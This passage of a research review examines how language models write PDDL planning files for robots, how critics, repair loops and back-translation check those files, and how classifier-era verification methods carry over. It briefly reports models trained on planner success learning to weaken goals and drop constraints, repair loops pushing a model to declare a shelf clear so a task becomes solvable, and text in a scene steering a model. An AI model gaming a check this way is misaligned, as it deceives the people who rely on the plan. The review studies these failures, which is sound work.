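In the kitchen, a model might write only `(on milk bottom-shelf)` as the goal. This is correct because the milk is the only item and the robot can't move it again, so the top shelf must still be clear once the milk is on the bottom one. Step 2 would add `clear(top-shelf)`, and the two files would match. The goal that allows either shelf would not match. Step 3 lets a file call the milk "carton" without penalty.

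Zuo and colleagues proved that the test accepts two files exactly when they represent equivalent planning problems. It covers few domains, because step 2 needs a separate program for each domain to run efficiently, and Planetarium has one only for Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floor Tile. The test also requires a correct reference file, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have, so researchers can use it to evaluate a translator, but the robot can't use it to check new translations.

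The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Without a worked example, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. These often-quoted numbers show that solvable files can be wrong, but they exaggerate how badly GPT-4o understood the descriptions, because a significant share of the errors came from models giving objects types in domains that have no types. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these errors.

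### Accepted files and matching files

Rosa and colleagues measured the same gap with the full set of five checks. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, wrote the files and served as the critic. If a file failed any check, the model received the diagnostics and tried again, up to twice. Each run had 60 problems from one of three sources: Planetarium, AutoPlanBench (a benchmark that uses templates to generate its English descriptions from PDDL files), and a set of tasks in PDDL 2.1, which extends the language with durations and numbers.

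They then compared the final files with reference files. They used Planetarium's test in the domains it covered, but elsewhere they had only a structural test, which allows different object names but otherwise requires the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimize. For prompts that included a worked example, the table shows the percentage of files that passed all five checks, then the percentage that matched the reference. The last two columns come from the paper's appendix, which repeats the experiment with stronger models.

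| Tasks | Test of match | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | Equivalence | 58 / 42 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, domains that Planetarium covers | Equivalence | 75 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, other domains | Structural | 48 / 65 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 67 |
| Temporal and numeric tasks | Structural | 73 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 22 |

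With GPT-4.1 mini on Planetarium, 35 files passed every check, but 12 of those did not match the reference. On the temporal and numeric tasks, 44 files passed every check, but only 4 of those matched the reference. The checks also wrongly rejected some files. In the third row, 18% of the files matched the reference but failed at least one check.

Rosa and colleagues warn that a mismatch is not always an error, because the structural test measures whether a model has reproduced one way of writing the task. In their appendix, all 60 of the Planetarium files that Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example were equivalent to the references, but only 46 passed the structural test. On the other AutoPlanBench domains, one worked example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 67% to 98%. Its files had passed every check both with and without the example, so the example probably did more to show it the benchmark's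 conventions than to improve its interpretation of the tasks.

Some of the mismatches are real errors, such as a missing objective or incomplete numerical starting values. But nobody has an equivalence test for these domains that would separate such errors from harmless differences, so the 7% figure doesn't show that the other 93% are wrong.

Stronger models now make few translation errors on the classical tasks that the equivalence test covers, which fits the scores above 92% that Balyo and colleagues found for game testers' goals. Without a worked example, GPT-5.5 produced 59 Planetarium files that all passed every check, including the critic, but 4 of them were not equivalent to the reference. The descriptions stay close to the PDDL, as Rosa and colleagues acknowledge, so ordinary requests would probably produce more errors.

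### How good is the critic?

To find out whether the critic could be trusted, Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of GPT-4.1 mini's files by hand. They judged each file against the English description, so a harmless difference from the reference did not count against it. The critic agreed with them in 13 cases:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

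This is close to chance. Two-thirds of the rejections in the sample were mistaken, but the sample was chosen to cover different kinds of output, so the proportions don't give error rates for ordinary use.

One of the files the critic wrongly accepted resembles the milk example. The instruction was for a planetary rover to deliver a soil sample and "minimize the recharge counter". The file had the right goal but no objective, so the planner could recharge the rover any number of times. Another file, which the critic wrongly rejected, described a crate that was clear and also on top of another crate. The critic labeled this a contradiction, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

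The prompt's design may have contributed to the wrong acceptances. The critic receives the results of the formal checks and an instruction to accept if they all pass, unless it can identify a concrete contradiction or omission. This discourages spurious complaints, but it also biases the only check on meaning towards approval, based on checks that do not test meaning.

Wrong rejections can also do harm, because they lead to repairs. Without a worked example, 40 of GPT-4.1 mini's first drafts matched the reference on the AutoPlanBench domains outside Planetarium's coverage. After repair, only 34 did, while the number of accepted files rose from 24 to 25. With an example, matches fell from 43 to 39 and acceptance didn't change. Repair helped on Planetarium, where without an example it raised acceptance from 33% to 50% and equivalence from 18% to 27%.

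Nobody audited GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 as critics in this way. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics, where *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested a two-stage review by language models on formal versions of mathematical statements. The review flagged 47 of the 57 versions that most human reviewers had judged unfaithful, and 4 of the 12 that most had judged faithful. This is much better than chance, but the review still missed about one in six of the unfaithful versions. Another model had already rejected every version in the sample, so the most deceptive errors may have been absent.

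A critic can also read the plan instead of the problem file. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) give one model the English description and the finished plan but withhold the PDDL, so that the PDDL's wording can't influence the verdict. In a task about moving rings between pegs, such a critic can notice that a plan lifts a ring with another one on top of it. With the milk, it would see that `(place milk top-shelf)` conflicts with "leave the top shelf free". But the critic sees only one plan, so if the planner happens to choose the bottom shelf, the plan is fine and the faulty goal goes unnoticed. This matters if the robot keeps the file and plans again.

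### Repairing a file until the planner succeeds

Many pipelines have no critic and use the planner's result as their main feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed this approach most fully in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. (This is a different team from the one that tested Blocksworld problems with 100 blocks.) They built NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 problem files in 13 domains with matching English descriptions. They used a template to generate each description from its file, and a planner had solved every problem.

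They trained small open-weight models on these pairs, then trained them further to prefer the reference file to damaged versions that were unsolvable or led to much worse plans. When a trained model's file fails, the system turns the error messages into specific instructions for a small edit, and repeats this up to five times. For example, a file for a delivery task may leave out the road between two towns. The file parses, but no truck can move, and the feedback leads the model to add the missing road.

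For the files that parsed, the table compares how often the planner solved them with how closely they resembled the references. Similarity is the number of facts two files share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Measure (%) | Untrained | Trained | Trained, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Solved | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| | Similarity | 52.9 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Solved | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
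| | Similarity | 61.5 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Solved | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| | Similarity | 39.9 | 29.2 | 31.5 |

Training changed both measures in the same direction, which is unsurprising because the models were learning from correct files. Repair is a better test of whether executability tracks faithfulness because it uses only the planner's feedback. With GPT-OSS-20B, repair returned planner success to its level before training, but similarity stayed eight points lower. With Qwen3, success rose slightly and similarity fell slightly. Similarity is a crude measure, because a file can match the reference on nearly every fact and still lack the one about the top shelf.

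The benchmark also favours this kind of repair because every test problem has a solution, so whenever the planner finds none, the file must be wrong. In a real kitchen, the task may be impossible. If both shelves are full, the faithful file has no plan, and a repair loop will keep prompting the model to change it. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) uses an agent to add starting facts whose absence prevents the planner from finding a solution. The agent's prompt tells it to add only facts that must be true according to the description, but the planner can't enforce that, and the easiest way to make the milk task solvable is to declare a shelf clear.

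Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured what happens when a model learns from the planner's verdict alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write both PDDL files, with a reward whenever the planner could solve them, and checked the results against reference tasks:

| Method | Solvable (%) | Solvable and faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o, no training | 35.5 | 28.3 |
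| Reward for solvable files only | 39.8 | 25.6 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 66.3 |

The model trained on solvability alone produced more solvable files than LLM+P but fewer faithful ones. The difference in models doesn't explain this, because LLM+P did almost as well with Qwen2.5-7B (34.8% solvable and 27.1% faithful). More than a third of the solvable files from the model trained on solvability were unfaithful. Of those, 38% had a weakened goal, the most common fault, and 15% had lost a constraint.

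The full method still uses only the planner's feedback, but the same model also learns to predict that feedback and to repair failed files. Compared with LLM+P, it raised the share of solvable files by 35 percentage points and the share of faithful ones by 38. Executability can therefore be a good training signal in the right setup, even though it is a poor measure of the result. Zhang and colleagues could tell which setup worked only because they had references to compare the files against.

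### Translating the file back into English

Only the user knows what the instruction meant, but most users can't read PDDL. A program could translate the file back into English for them. The faithful file would become "Put the milk on the bottom shelf, with the top shelf clear", and the faulty one "Put the milk on either shelf". A user who wanted the top shelf clear would probably notice the difference. Comparing several sampled translations could miss the error if they had all dropped the same condition.

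The best evidence that back-translation exposes errors comes from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with a language model as the reader. The test used 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a program contract or mathematical theorem. One model translates the formal text into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the back-translation described removing the last element, which made a wrong index in the contract obvious.

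This method scored 8 to 10 points higher than showing one model the requirement and the formal text together, when accuracy on faithful and unfaithful pairs was averaged. About half of that advantage remained when the single model received the same detailed guidance. The advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge, which was already good at comparing the requirement and the formal text directly. The translator normally does not see the requirement. When it could, the method caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful texts, presumably because the translation echoed what the text was supposed to mean.

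It is less clear whether people would do as well. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether various temporal logic specifications guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. They chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time, and an English version of the formula made no significant difference. They also tended to approve specifications, so they did worst on those that allowed the team to lose. People should find it easier to decide whether one sentence matches their own request, because the participants in this study had to work out everything a specification permitted, and their English version followed the formula symbol by symbol.

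Expert review gives more encouraging results. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a benchmark of program specifications in which reviewers compared each formal text with its description. Of 14 errors in the specifications, human review alone found 9, proof attempts alone found 2, and both found 3. For each of those 9, a proof had already succeeded, but it proved the wrong statement.

None of these studies showed a user a back-translated problem file, and Rosa and colleagues leave explaining the PDDL to the user for future work. Translating PDDL back into English doesn't require a language model. AutoPlanBench and NL-PDDL-Bench already do it with fixed templates, which can't silently add a condition that is missing from the file. It makes sense to start with goals, because most fit in a sentence or two. A list of starting facts can be dozens of lines long, and the user would have to look at the shelves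 to check it.

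## Is the gap wider than it was with trained classifiers?

Trained classifiers also gave robots false beliefs, and a robot can break a bowl it failed to detect whichever kind of model made the error. Whether language models have made the problem worse depends on how many different errors are possible, how often they occur, how far a single error spreads, how well an engineer can estimate the error rate before the robot starts work, and who can influence the model's input.

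### Counting the possible errors

Suppose a detector gives each shelf one of four labels: clear, partly full, full or out of view. A confusion matrix, which records how often each true state received each label on a test set, has 4 × 4 = 16 entries, 12 of which count errors. A few thousand labelled photographs are enough to fill it in. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a matrix from 11,108 images for a network that helps steer aircraft along taxiways. Trained classifiers made errors too, and that network recognized one of its three heading states only 67.5% of the time.

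Suppose a language model describes ten blocks with the predicates of Blocksworld. If no block can rest on itself, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible facts of the form on(x, y), plus 10 each for clear, ontable and holding, for a total of 120. Each fact is either in the file or not, so there are 2^120, or about 10^36, possible sets of facts.

Nearly all of these sets describe something impossible, such as two blocks each resting on the other. Ten real blocks can be arranged in only about 105 million ways, including those with a block in the robot's gripper. Even if exclusion rules rejected every impossible set, a confusion matrix for the rest would have about 10^16 entries. That count also leaves out the goal, which can be any set of the same 120 facts, and any mistakes about which objects exist.

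Most of this growth comes from the size of the task, though. Trained classifiers reporting the same 120 facts would also have 10^36 possible outputs. Engineers can avoid the huge table by pooling the results for each predicate. Four predicates, each with a two-by-two table, need 16 entries in total, the same number as the shelf detector. Pooling assumes that the model is equally accurate on every pair of blocks and that its errors are independent. Azran and colleagues also assume independence, apart from rules about which facts exclude or require one another, and warn that unmodelled correlations can make the planner overcautious.

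The main difference is that a language model can name objects that aren't on a fixed list and write goals and rules as well as facts, so it can get any of these wrong. Some trained classifiers can't make such errors because they can't attempt the task. SORNet, for example, has a separate network for each predicate and gives no answer about any other. The number of possible wrong files matters less than how many of them look right. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a method for translating logic puzzles, starts from the observation that many formal versions of a text can seem plausible when only a few are faithful.

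### Objects that are not there

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models invent objects. They gave 12 models a household task in English and a text list of the objects in the scene, and asked them to write the goal in temporal logic. They then changed the inputs so that the task and the scene no longer matched. The table shows results for six of the models in the VirtualHome simulator, as the percentage of objects in their goals that were not in the scene.

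| Model | Ordinary task | Task mentions an absent object in passing | One needed object removed | All needed objects absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 52.6 |

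On ordinary tasks, most of the models rarely invented anything. They did so more often when the request didn't fit the scene. In one case, the request was to put a book on a shelf, but the scene contained only a scanner, a table and a floor. The model should have declined, but it wrote a goal with the book on the shelf. A classifier can also report an object that isn't there, but the request can't cause that mistake because the classifier never receives it.

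A program could catch all these inventions by comparing each goal with the list of objects, which is essentially how the researchers scored them. This works because the model didn't write the list. If the same model also writes the object list from a photograph, it can include the imaginary shelf in that list too, and the conformity checker will accept the file.

Some of the wrong goals mentioned only real objects. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. No formal check would reject this goal, since the shower exists and the robot can turn it on.

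All 12 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. Omissions are the more common error with photographs, as He and colleagues found.

### The same questions for both

*Predicate Hierarchies Improve Few-Shot State Classification* (Jin, Hsu and Wu, 2025) directly compares several trained models with GPT-4V, a vision-language model, on the same yes-or-no questions about the same images. Jin, Hsu and Wu trained the models on simulated scenes, with 200 labelled examples for each relation or property, such as whether a cup is next to a plate. GPT-4V received no training for the task. PHIER is their own classifier, and Re-Attention is an older question-answering model that they trained on the same data. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

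| Test | Re-Attention | PHIER | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (simple simulator), familiar questions | 95.9 | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| CALVIN, unfamiliar questions | 67.4 | 89.9 | 56.3 |
| BEHAVIOR (realistic simulator), familiar questions | 82.8 | 85.9 | 66.1 |
| BEHAVIOR, unfamiliar questions | 65.2 | 82.0 | 70.6 |
| Real photographs | 37.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 |

The unfamiliar questions used new predicates or new combinations of predicates and objects, and the trained models received five examples of each new predicate. The classifiers were much more accurate on familiar questions. In CALVIN, GPT-4V got about 41% of these wrong, and the two classifiers got about 5% wrong. But on CALVIN's unfamiliar questions, Re-Attention's accuracy fell by 29 points, while GPT-4V's fell by two. On real photographs, which none of the classifiers had trained on, GPT-4V was more accurate than all of them, and Re-Attention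 did worse than random guessing. With two real examples for each new query, PHIER's accuracy rose to 70.3%, almost the same as GPT-4V's.

The best argument that the gap has narrowed is that pretrained models learn from such broad data that fewer scenes are new to them. A home contains many things that nobody photographed for a classifier's training set, and Jin and colleagues note that there are too many object-predicate combinations to collect data for all of them. But at 71%, neither kind of system was fit to control a robot arm near glassware, and a robot that works in one kitchen for years may mostly encounter familiar scenes, where broader training matters less.

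GPT-4V dates from 2023, and there appears to be no published repeat of this test with a current model. Newer evidence comes from neighbouring tasks and points both ways:

- *Look, Reason, Draw a Region* (2026) presents a model with 11.2 million trainable parameters for marking a spot in a room that fits a spatial description. On a benchmark of home scenes, it beat the published scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its own score was only about 30%.
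- In *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions about spatial layout, models with special spatial training scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, where guessing would give 25.9%. Every general-purpose model did better, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 58.0%.

The results may mean that special training helps with its intended task but little beyond it, as in CALVIN. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can give a planner true-or-false facts, so it is unknown whether a 2026 model misreads a kitchen shelf more often than a classifier trained on that kitchen.

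The distinction is also less sharp than it was, because PHIER and many other recent classifiers contain pretrained image and text encoders. *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025) reports that its planner never succeeded at a water-boiling task when a vision-language model supplied the facts. The paper still expects such models to become more reliable and to complement trained classifiers, which would remain useful for geometric and spatial concepts.

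### How far one error spreads

A symbolic planner treats a false fact the same way regardless of its source. In its robot experiments, *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports much higher accuracy on individual predicates than success at planning, partly because a single wrong truth value can make a plan fail. A wrong value from a trained classifier would have the same effect.

More of the file depends on a single reading when a language model writes it than when a classifier does. In the ten-block example, each block appears in 21 of the 120 possible facts: 18 about what is on what, and one each for clear, ontable and holding. If the model overlooks a block when it lists the objects, all 21 disappear. A classifier that works from a fixed list can't leave out a block, though it can still get any of the 21 facts wrong.

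Errors can also persist. The system in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) includes the model's earlier answers in its next prompt, which can help the model keep track of things it can no longer see, but may also let a wrong answer influence the next one. When one model writes the goal, the facts and the rules, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. If it takes "clear" to mean "completely empty", it may write a precondition and a starting fact that match each other but are both wrong for the household. With trained classifiers, an engineer could make the same mistake when defining "clear" in the domain file and the training labels, but the definition stayed the same from one request to the next.

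A wrong fact does no more damage than it did with trained classifiers, but a wrong object, goal or rule can do much more. How much more depends on how much of the planner's input file the model writes. A system that asks a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about a fixed list of objects is in nearly the same position as one that uses a trained classifier.

### Knowing the error rate in advance

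Engineers can tolerate a high error rate if they know what it is. The confusion matrix for the taxiway network described its weaknesses well enough for Păsăreanu and colleagues to calculate risks from it, assuming that future images would resemble the test set. That assumption fails for a classifier when the light or the furniture changes, and a language model's input can also change in wording.

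*LTLGuard* (2026), a system that translates English requirements into temporal logic, gives a small example of how rewording a requirement can cause translation errors. One test with Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, used three requirements that can't all hold: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver found the contradiction. When the second requirement was reworded as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as □¬request, which means that no request is ever made. The solver still found a contradiction, but for the wrong reason. With "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and".

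These tests covered only a handful of sentences. The larger studies come from mathematics, where models translate theorems into the language of Lean, a proof checker. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) reports that the translations of a theorem and its rewording were equivalent in only 19% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model. Most of the mismatches involved a translation that didn't compile, which a program detects immediately. Stronger models still vary with wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro translated between 17.2% and 22.5% of the same theorems and proofs completely correctly, depending on the style of wording. Theorems are much harder to translate than a request about milk, so the size of these effects may not carry over to planning.

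Models' answers to questions about images also depend on wording. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a different prompt raised a Gemini model's score from 44% to 87% on 100 questions about spatial relations, but general-purpose prompts of this kind did not improve GLM's score. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), GPT-4o scored 96.1% when the object named first in the question was on the left and 90.6% when it was on the right. The score of o4-mini, a reasoning model, varied by about one point.

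For scene facts, an engineer can largely remove this problem by using a fixed set of questions and measuring the error rate on those. Engineers can't control how users phrase requests, so measured error rates are less dependable for goals than for facts.

Variation between repeated runs is a smaller source of uncertainty. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even with settings meant to prevent it. The variation is often modest. Amrollahi and colleagues translated traffic law three times, and 128, 125 and 132 rules passed their round-trip check, though not necessarily the same rules each time. In *ARIA* (2026), a system for testing car infotainment software with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25 of 30 repeated runs agreed with the most common result for their test. Most of the other five failed to finish, and no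 two runs of the same test reached contradictory verdicts.

A model's confidence could help if it were calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. An engineer can ask the model to state a percentage, or use the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes". Azran and colleagues base their planning on a probability for each fact, but they observe that vision-language models typically learn from images in which the relevant information is visible. Such training may not prepare a model to judge facts about things outside the frame, such as a shelf the camera can't see. Measurements of how well either kind of confidence is calibrated on planning facts appear to be missing from the literature, so engineers don't yet have a good reason to treat a model's "80%" as an 80% chance.

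Updates are another difficulty. On tasks in which every needed object was absent, Gemini 2.0 Flash invented 6.0% of the objects it mentioned. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, invented 36.0%, or 18.4% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. On ordinary tasks the two models were almost identical, so a routine test before the upgrade would have missed the change. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can keep the version they tested, as with a classifier, but the provider of a hosted model may withdraw it.

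The case for a wider gap is strongest here, at least for goals and rules. Evidence about language-model agents in general is also thin. Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of nine main claims in their survey and gave seven the lowest rating, because each of those seven rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### Who can influence the input

Text placed in a scene or document can steer a language model, but an ordinary classifier does not treat text as instructions.

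Users can also mislead a model by accident. In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the instruction was to place books on a shelf and avoid bumping into the printer. There was no printer, but the model wrote a goal that the robot must not touch it. That goal is harmless because the robot can't touch an absent printer. The larger models mostly ignored absent objects, while Gemma 2 9B included about four-fifths of them in its goals.

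Anyone who could move a jar or block the camera could already mislead a classifier, and they can mislead a vision-language model the same way. Language models add new ways to mislead the system, so the gap is wider on this point. How much wider depends on the setting. A robot that takes orders from one family and reads no documents is less exposed than a system that turns outsiders' documents into rules.

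### Saying "unknown" and asking again

A language model can decline to answer, whereas a classifier has to choose one of its labels and, without an "out of view" label, will call a hidden shelf clear or full. When the task was to turn on a light in a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that it didn't have enough information about the light. It did not always do this, and none of the other 11 models explicitly refused.

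An "unknown" answer helps only if the rest of the system uses it. *From Pixels to Predicates* lets the model answer "unknown" about a fact but then treats that answer as false, as a planner does with any fact missing from a PDDL file. A program could instead stop and send the robot to look, which would give the model an advantage over a classifier that has no "unknown" label.

People and programs can also question a language model about its output. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback on Llama 3 8B, a small model that had put 61% of the absent objects into its goals when the task mentioned them in passing. General advice reduced this to 46%, and naming the imaginary objects reduced it to zero. In scenes with none of the needed objects, naming them lowered the rate only from 66% to 25%, so the model still often produced impossible goals. Naming them also required a correct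 list of objects, which a robot may not have. Asking again about the same photograph did little in tests by Merler and colleagues, but Albinhassan and colleagues found that new views helped exploring robots.

Small classifiers can also repeat a check, by running on every frame. In *ConditionNET*, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on recordings of a robot pouring drinks and wiping counters to recognize whether an action's preconditions or effects hold. The model is fast enough to process each camera image as it arrives, and it reports a problem only after eight consecutive frames agree. This filters out brief mistakes, but if the model can't recognize a bowl, it will miss the bowl in all eight frames. Sliwowski and Lee consider very large vision-language models too slow for such monitoring.

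The last advantage is that people can read what a language model writes, whereas they can learn nothing from reading a classifier's weights. In another test, the task was to pick up a cat and rub it, but there was no cat. The model wrote that the goal could not be fulfilled and that it would instead set the goal of picking up and holding some clothes. Anyone who read this would have stopped the robot. The advantage is greatest for goals and rules, because checking a fact about the scene still requires looking at the scene.

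## Which older methods for learned perception still work?

Engineers were building robots around unreliable classifiers long before language models could write PDDL. Some checked that the robot's program would choose sensibly whatever the classifier's output. Others measured the classifier's errors and calculated the resulting risk, or compared several sources of information while the robot was running. These methods mostly treat the classifier as a black box, so an engineer can replace it with a language model and still use them. The results hold only if the language model also meets the methods' assumptions about the classifier.

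### Trying every possible answer

The model checker AJPF tries every combination of percepts, right or wrong. Because it does this before the robot starts work, the check doesn't slow the robot down, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out. The method requires no assumptions about how accurate perception is, but it needs a complete list of possible percepts, which for a classifier is its list of labels.

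A language model meets this condition if it can only choose from a fixed list. In the kitchen, it could answer yes or no for each of the five possible facts, and a short program could discard any other output. AJPF would then have 2⁵ = 32 combinations to try at each step, and its proof would hold for any language model, however inaccurate. The proof would still concern the agent's beliefs, as it did with classifiers.

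The 84 possible facts in ViPlan's version of Blocksworld have about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations. Most of these are impossible, and an engineer could leave them out of the check. But a language model can still report impossible combinations, so the robot would then need a program that rejects them during operation.

Lilobot, a chat program that trains volunteers for a Dutch children's helpline, comes close to the right design. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes how it plays a bullied child whose reactions depend on a BDI program. The trainee can type anything, and a language model matches each message to one of 38 intents, such as asking how the child feels, or returns "unknown". The intent then changes the child's beliefs, for example about whether the trainee can be trusted. A model checker would have only 39 outcomes to try for each message.

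Al Owayyed and colleagues evaluated Lilobot with human raters and volunteers, and did not model-check it. On 12 test messages containing 14 intents, the language model found all 14, compared with 12 for the older rule-based version and a median of 13 for four people. The test was so small that, even if the intents were a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 77% at 95% confidence. When the intent is unknown, the language model bypasses the BDI program and writes the child's reply itself. It also chooses the wording of the other replies, so a proof about the program would cover how the child's beliefs and goals change, but not what the trainee reads.

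The method can handle goals the same way it handles facts if users can only choose from a list of errands. A request to store the milk is then one more percept, which the checker can issue at any moment. But if the language model can write any formula as a goal, the possible goals are unlimited, and the check does not cover any run in which the robot pursues a goal that is not on the list.

New rules cause a more basic problem because they change the program. Suppose the language model adds this plan to the kitchen agent:

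```
+!store(milk) : { B holding(milk) } <- place(milk, S);
```

The guard no longer mentions a clear shelf, and the earlier proof covered a program without this plan. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025) describes agents that get new plans from a language model while they run. The study assesses the quality of those plans, but a proof about the original program would not extend to them.

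In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues consider the same difficulty for a Mars rover that learns new descriptions of its actions when the old ones stop working. They assume that AJPF has to check the agent again if a changed action leads to changed plans. They hope to find cases in which a replacement action with the same effects would not require a full check.

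A second check would catch the faulty milk plan if someone had already written the right property, for example that the agent never places anything on a shelf it doesn't believe is clear. But the check would have to finish before the robot used the plan, and one of the satellite checks by Dennis and colleagues took over an hour.

Some proofs can cover replies in free text as well as items on a list. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for AI agents and the flow of information through them. Its machine-checked proofs treat the language model as an arbitrary function that returns text each time it is called, so the theorems hold for every reply a model could give. A proof like this can establish what a program does with a reply, but not that the reply is right. It could show, for instance, that the robot never puts the milk down without first asking about the shelf.

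### Turning error counts into a risk

A checker that tries every possible answer treats a one-in-a-million misreading the same as a common one. Estimating the probability of an accident also requires error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates to analyse an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line.

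1. They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three.
2. They ran the network on their 11,108 test images and made one confusion matrix for distance and one for heading.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 images, and the network reported "straight" for 4,748 of them, so the probability of a correct reading is 0.675.
4. They replaced the camera and the network with a random draw from these probabilities, and connected it to simple models of the controller and of the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.
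5. PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, calculated how likely the aircraft was to go more than 8 metres from the line, or turn more than 35 degrees from it, within a given number of steps.

The probabilities for the heading were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

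Together with the matching table for distance, these figures imply that an aircraft on the line and heading straight continues straight in only about 61% of steps. It turns right in 27% of steps and left in 12%, because the controller is correcting an error that exists only in the network's estimate. A later reading can bring the aircraft back, and the chain accounts for these recoveries as well as the mistakes, which is the method's main advantage over an accuracy figure alone. The method is also fast, with PRISM needing less than a tenth of a second for a query about 30 steps.

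The team then added a run-time guard, a set of rules that uses the network's internal values to flag images it will probably misread. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on all images. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. In the PRISM analysis, the guard made both kinds of error less likely and rarely led to an abort. But the analysis treats each image as passing or failing independently, which gives ten failures in a row a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In practice, fog could affect all ten images.

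The calculation assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. Researchers have since tried to relax these assumptions.

### Darkness, small samples and changing conditions

TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate confusion matrix for each condition and calculates the risk over two periods of 20 steps. The calculated risks are worst cases for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

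| Lighting | Probability of leaving the safe range |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the risk tenfold in good light and seriously understates it in the dark. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. If the probability of an error is at most ε in any one period, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k* over *k* periods in any order, provided the assumption about the starting position holds again after each period.

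Someone still has to list the conditions and collect test data for each. With a language model, the list should include the question's wording and the model's version as well as the lighting.

Even with the right conditions, an error rate from a finite test is only an estimate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each estimate with a range. Their example is a car that brakes when its object detector reports an obstacle:

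1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, such as 5 metres each.
2. For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the detector reports the obstacle. The individual intervals have to be stricter than the overall result. For 95% confidence overall with 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75%.
3. They widen each interval, because the detector may do better at one end of a bin than at the other. A curve fitted to all the data determines how much to add.
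4. PRISM finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that are consistent with all the ranges.

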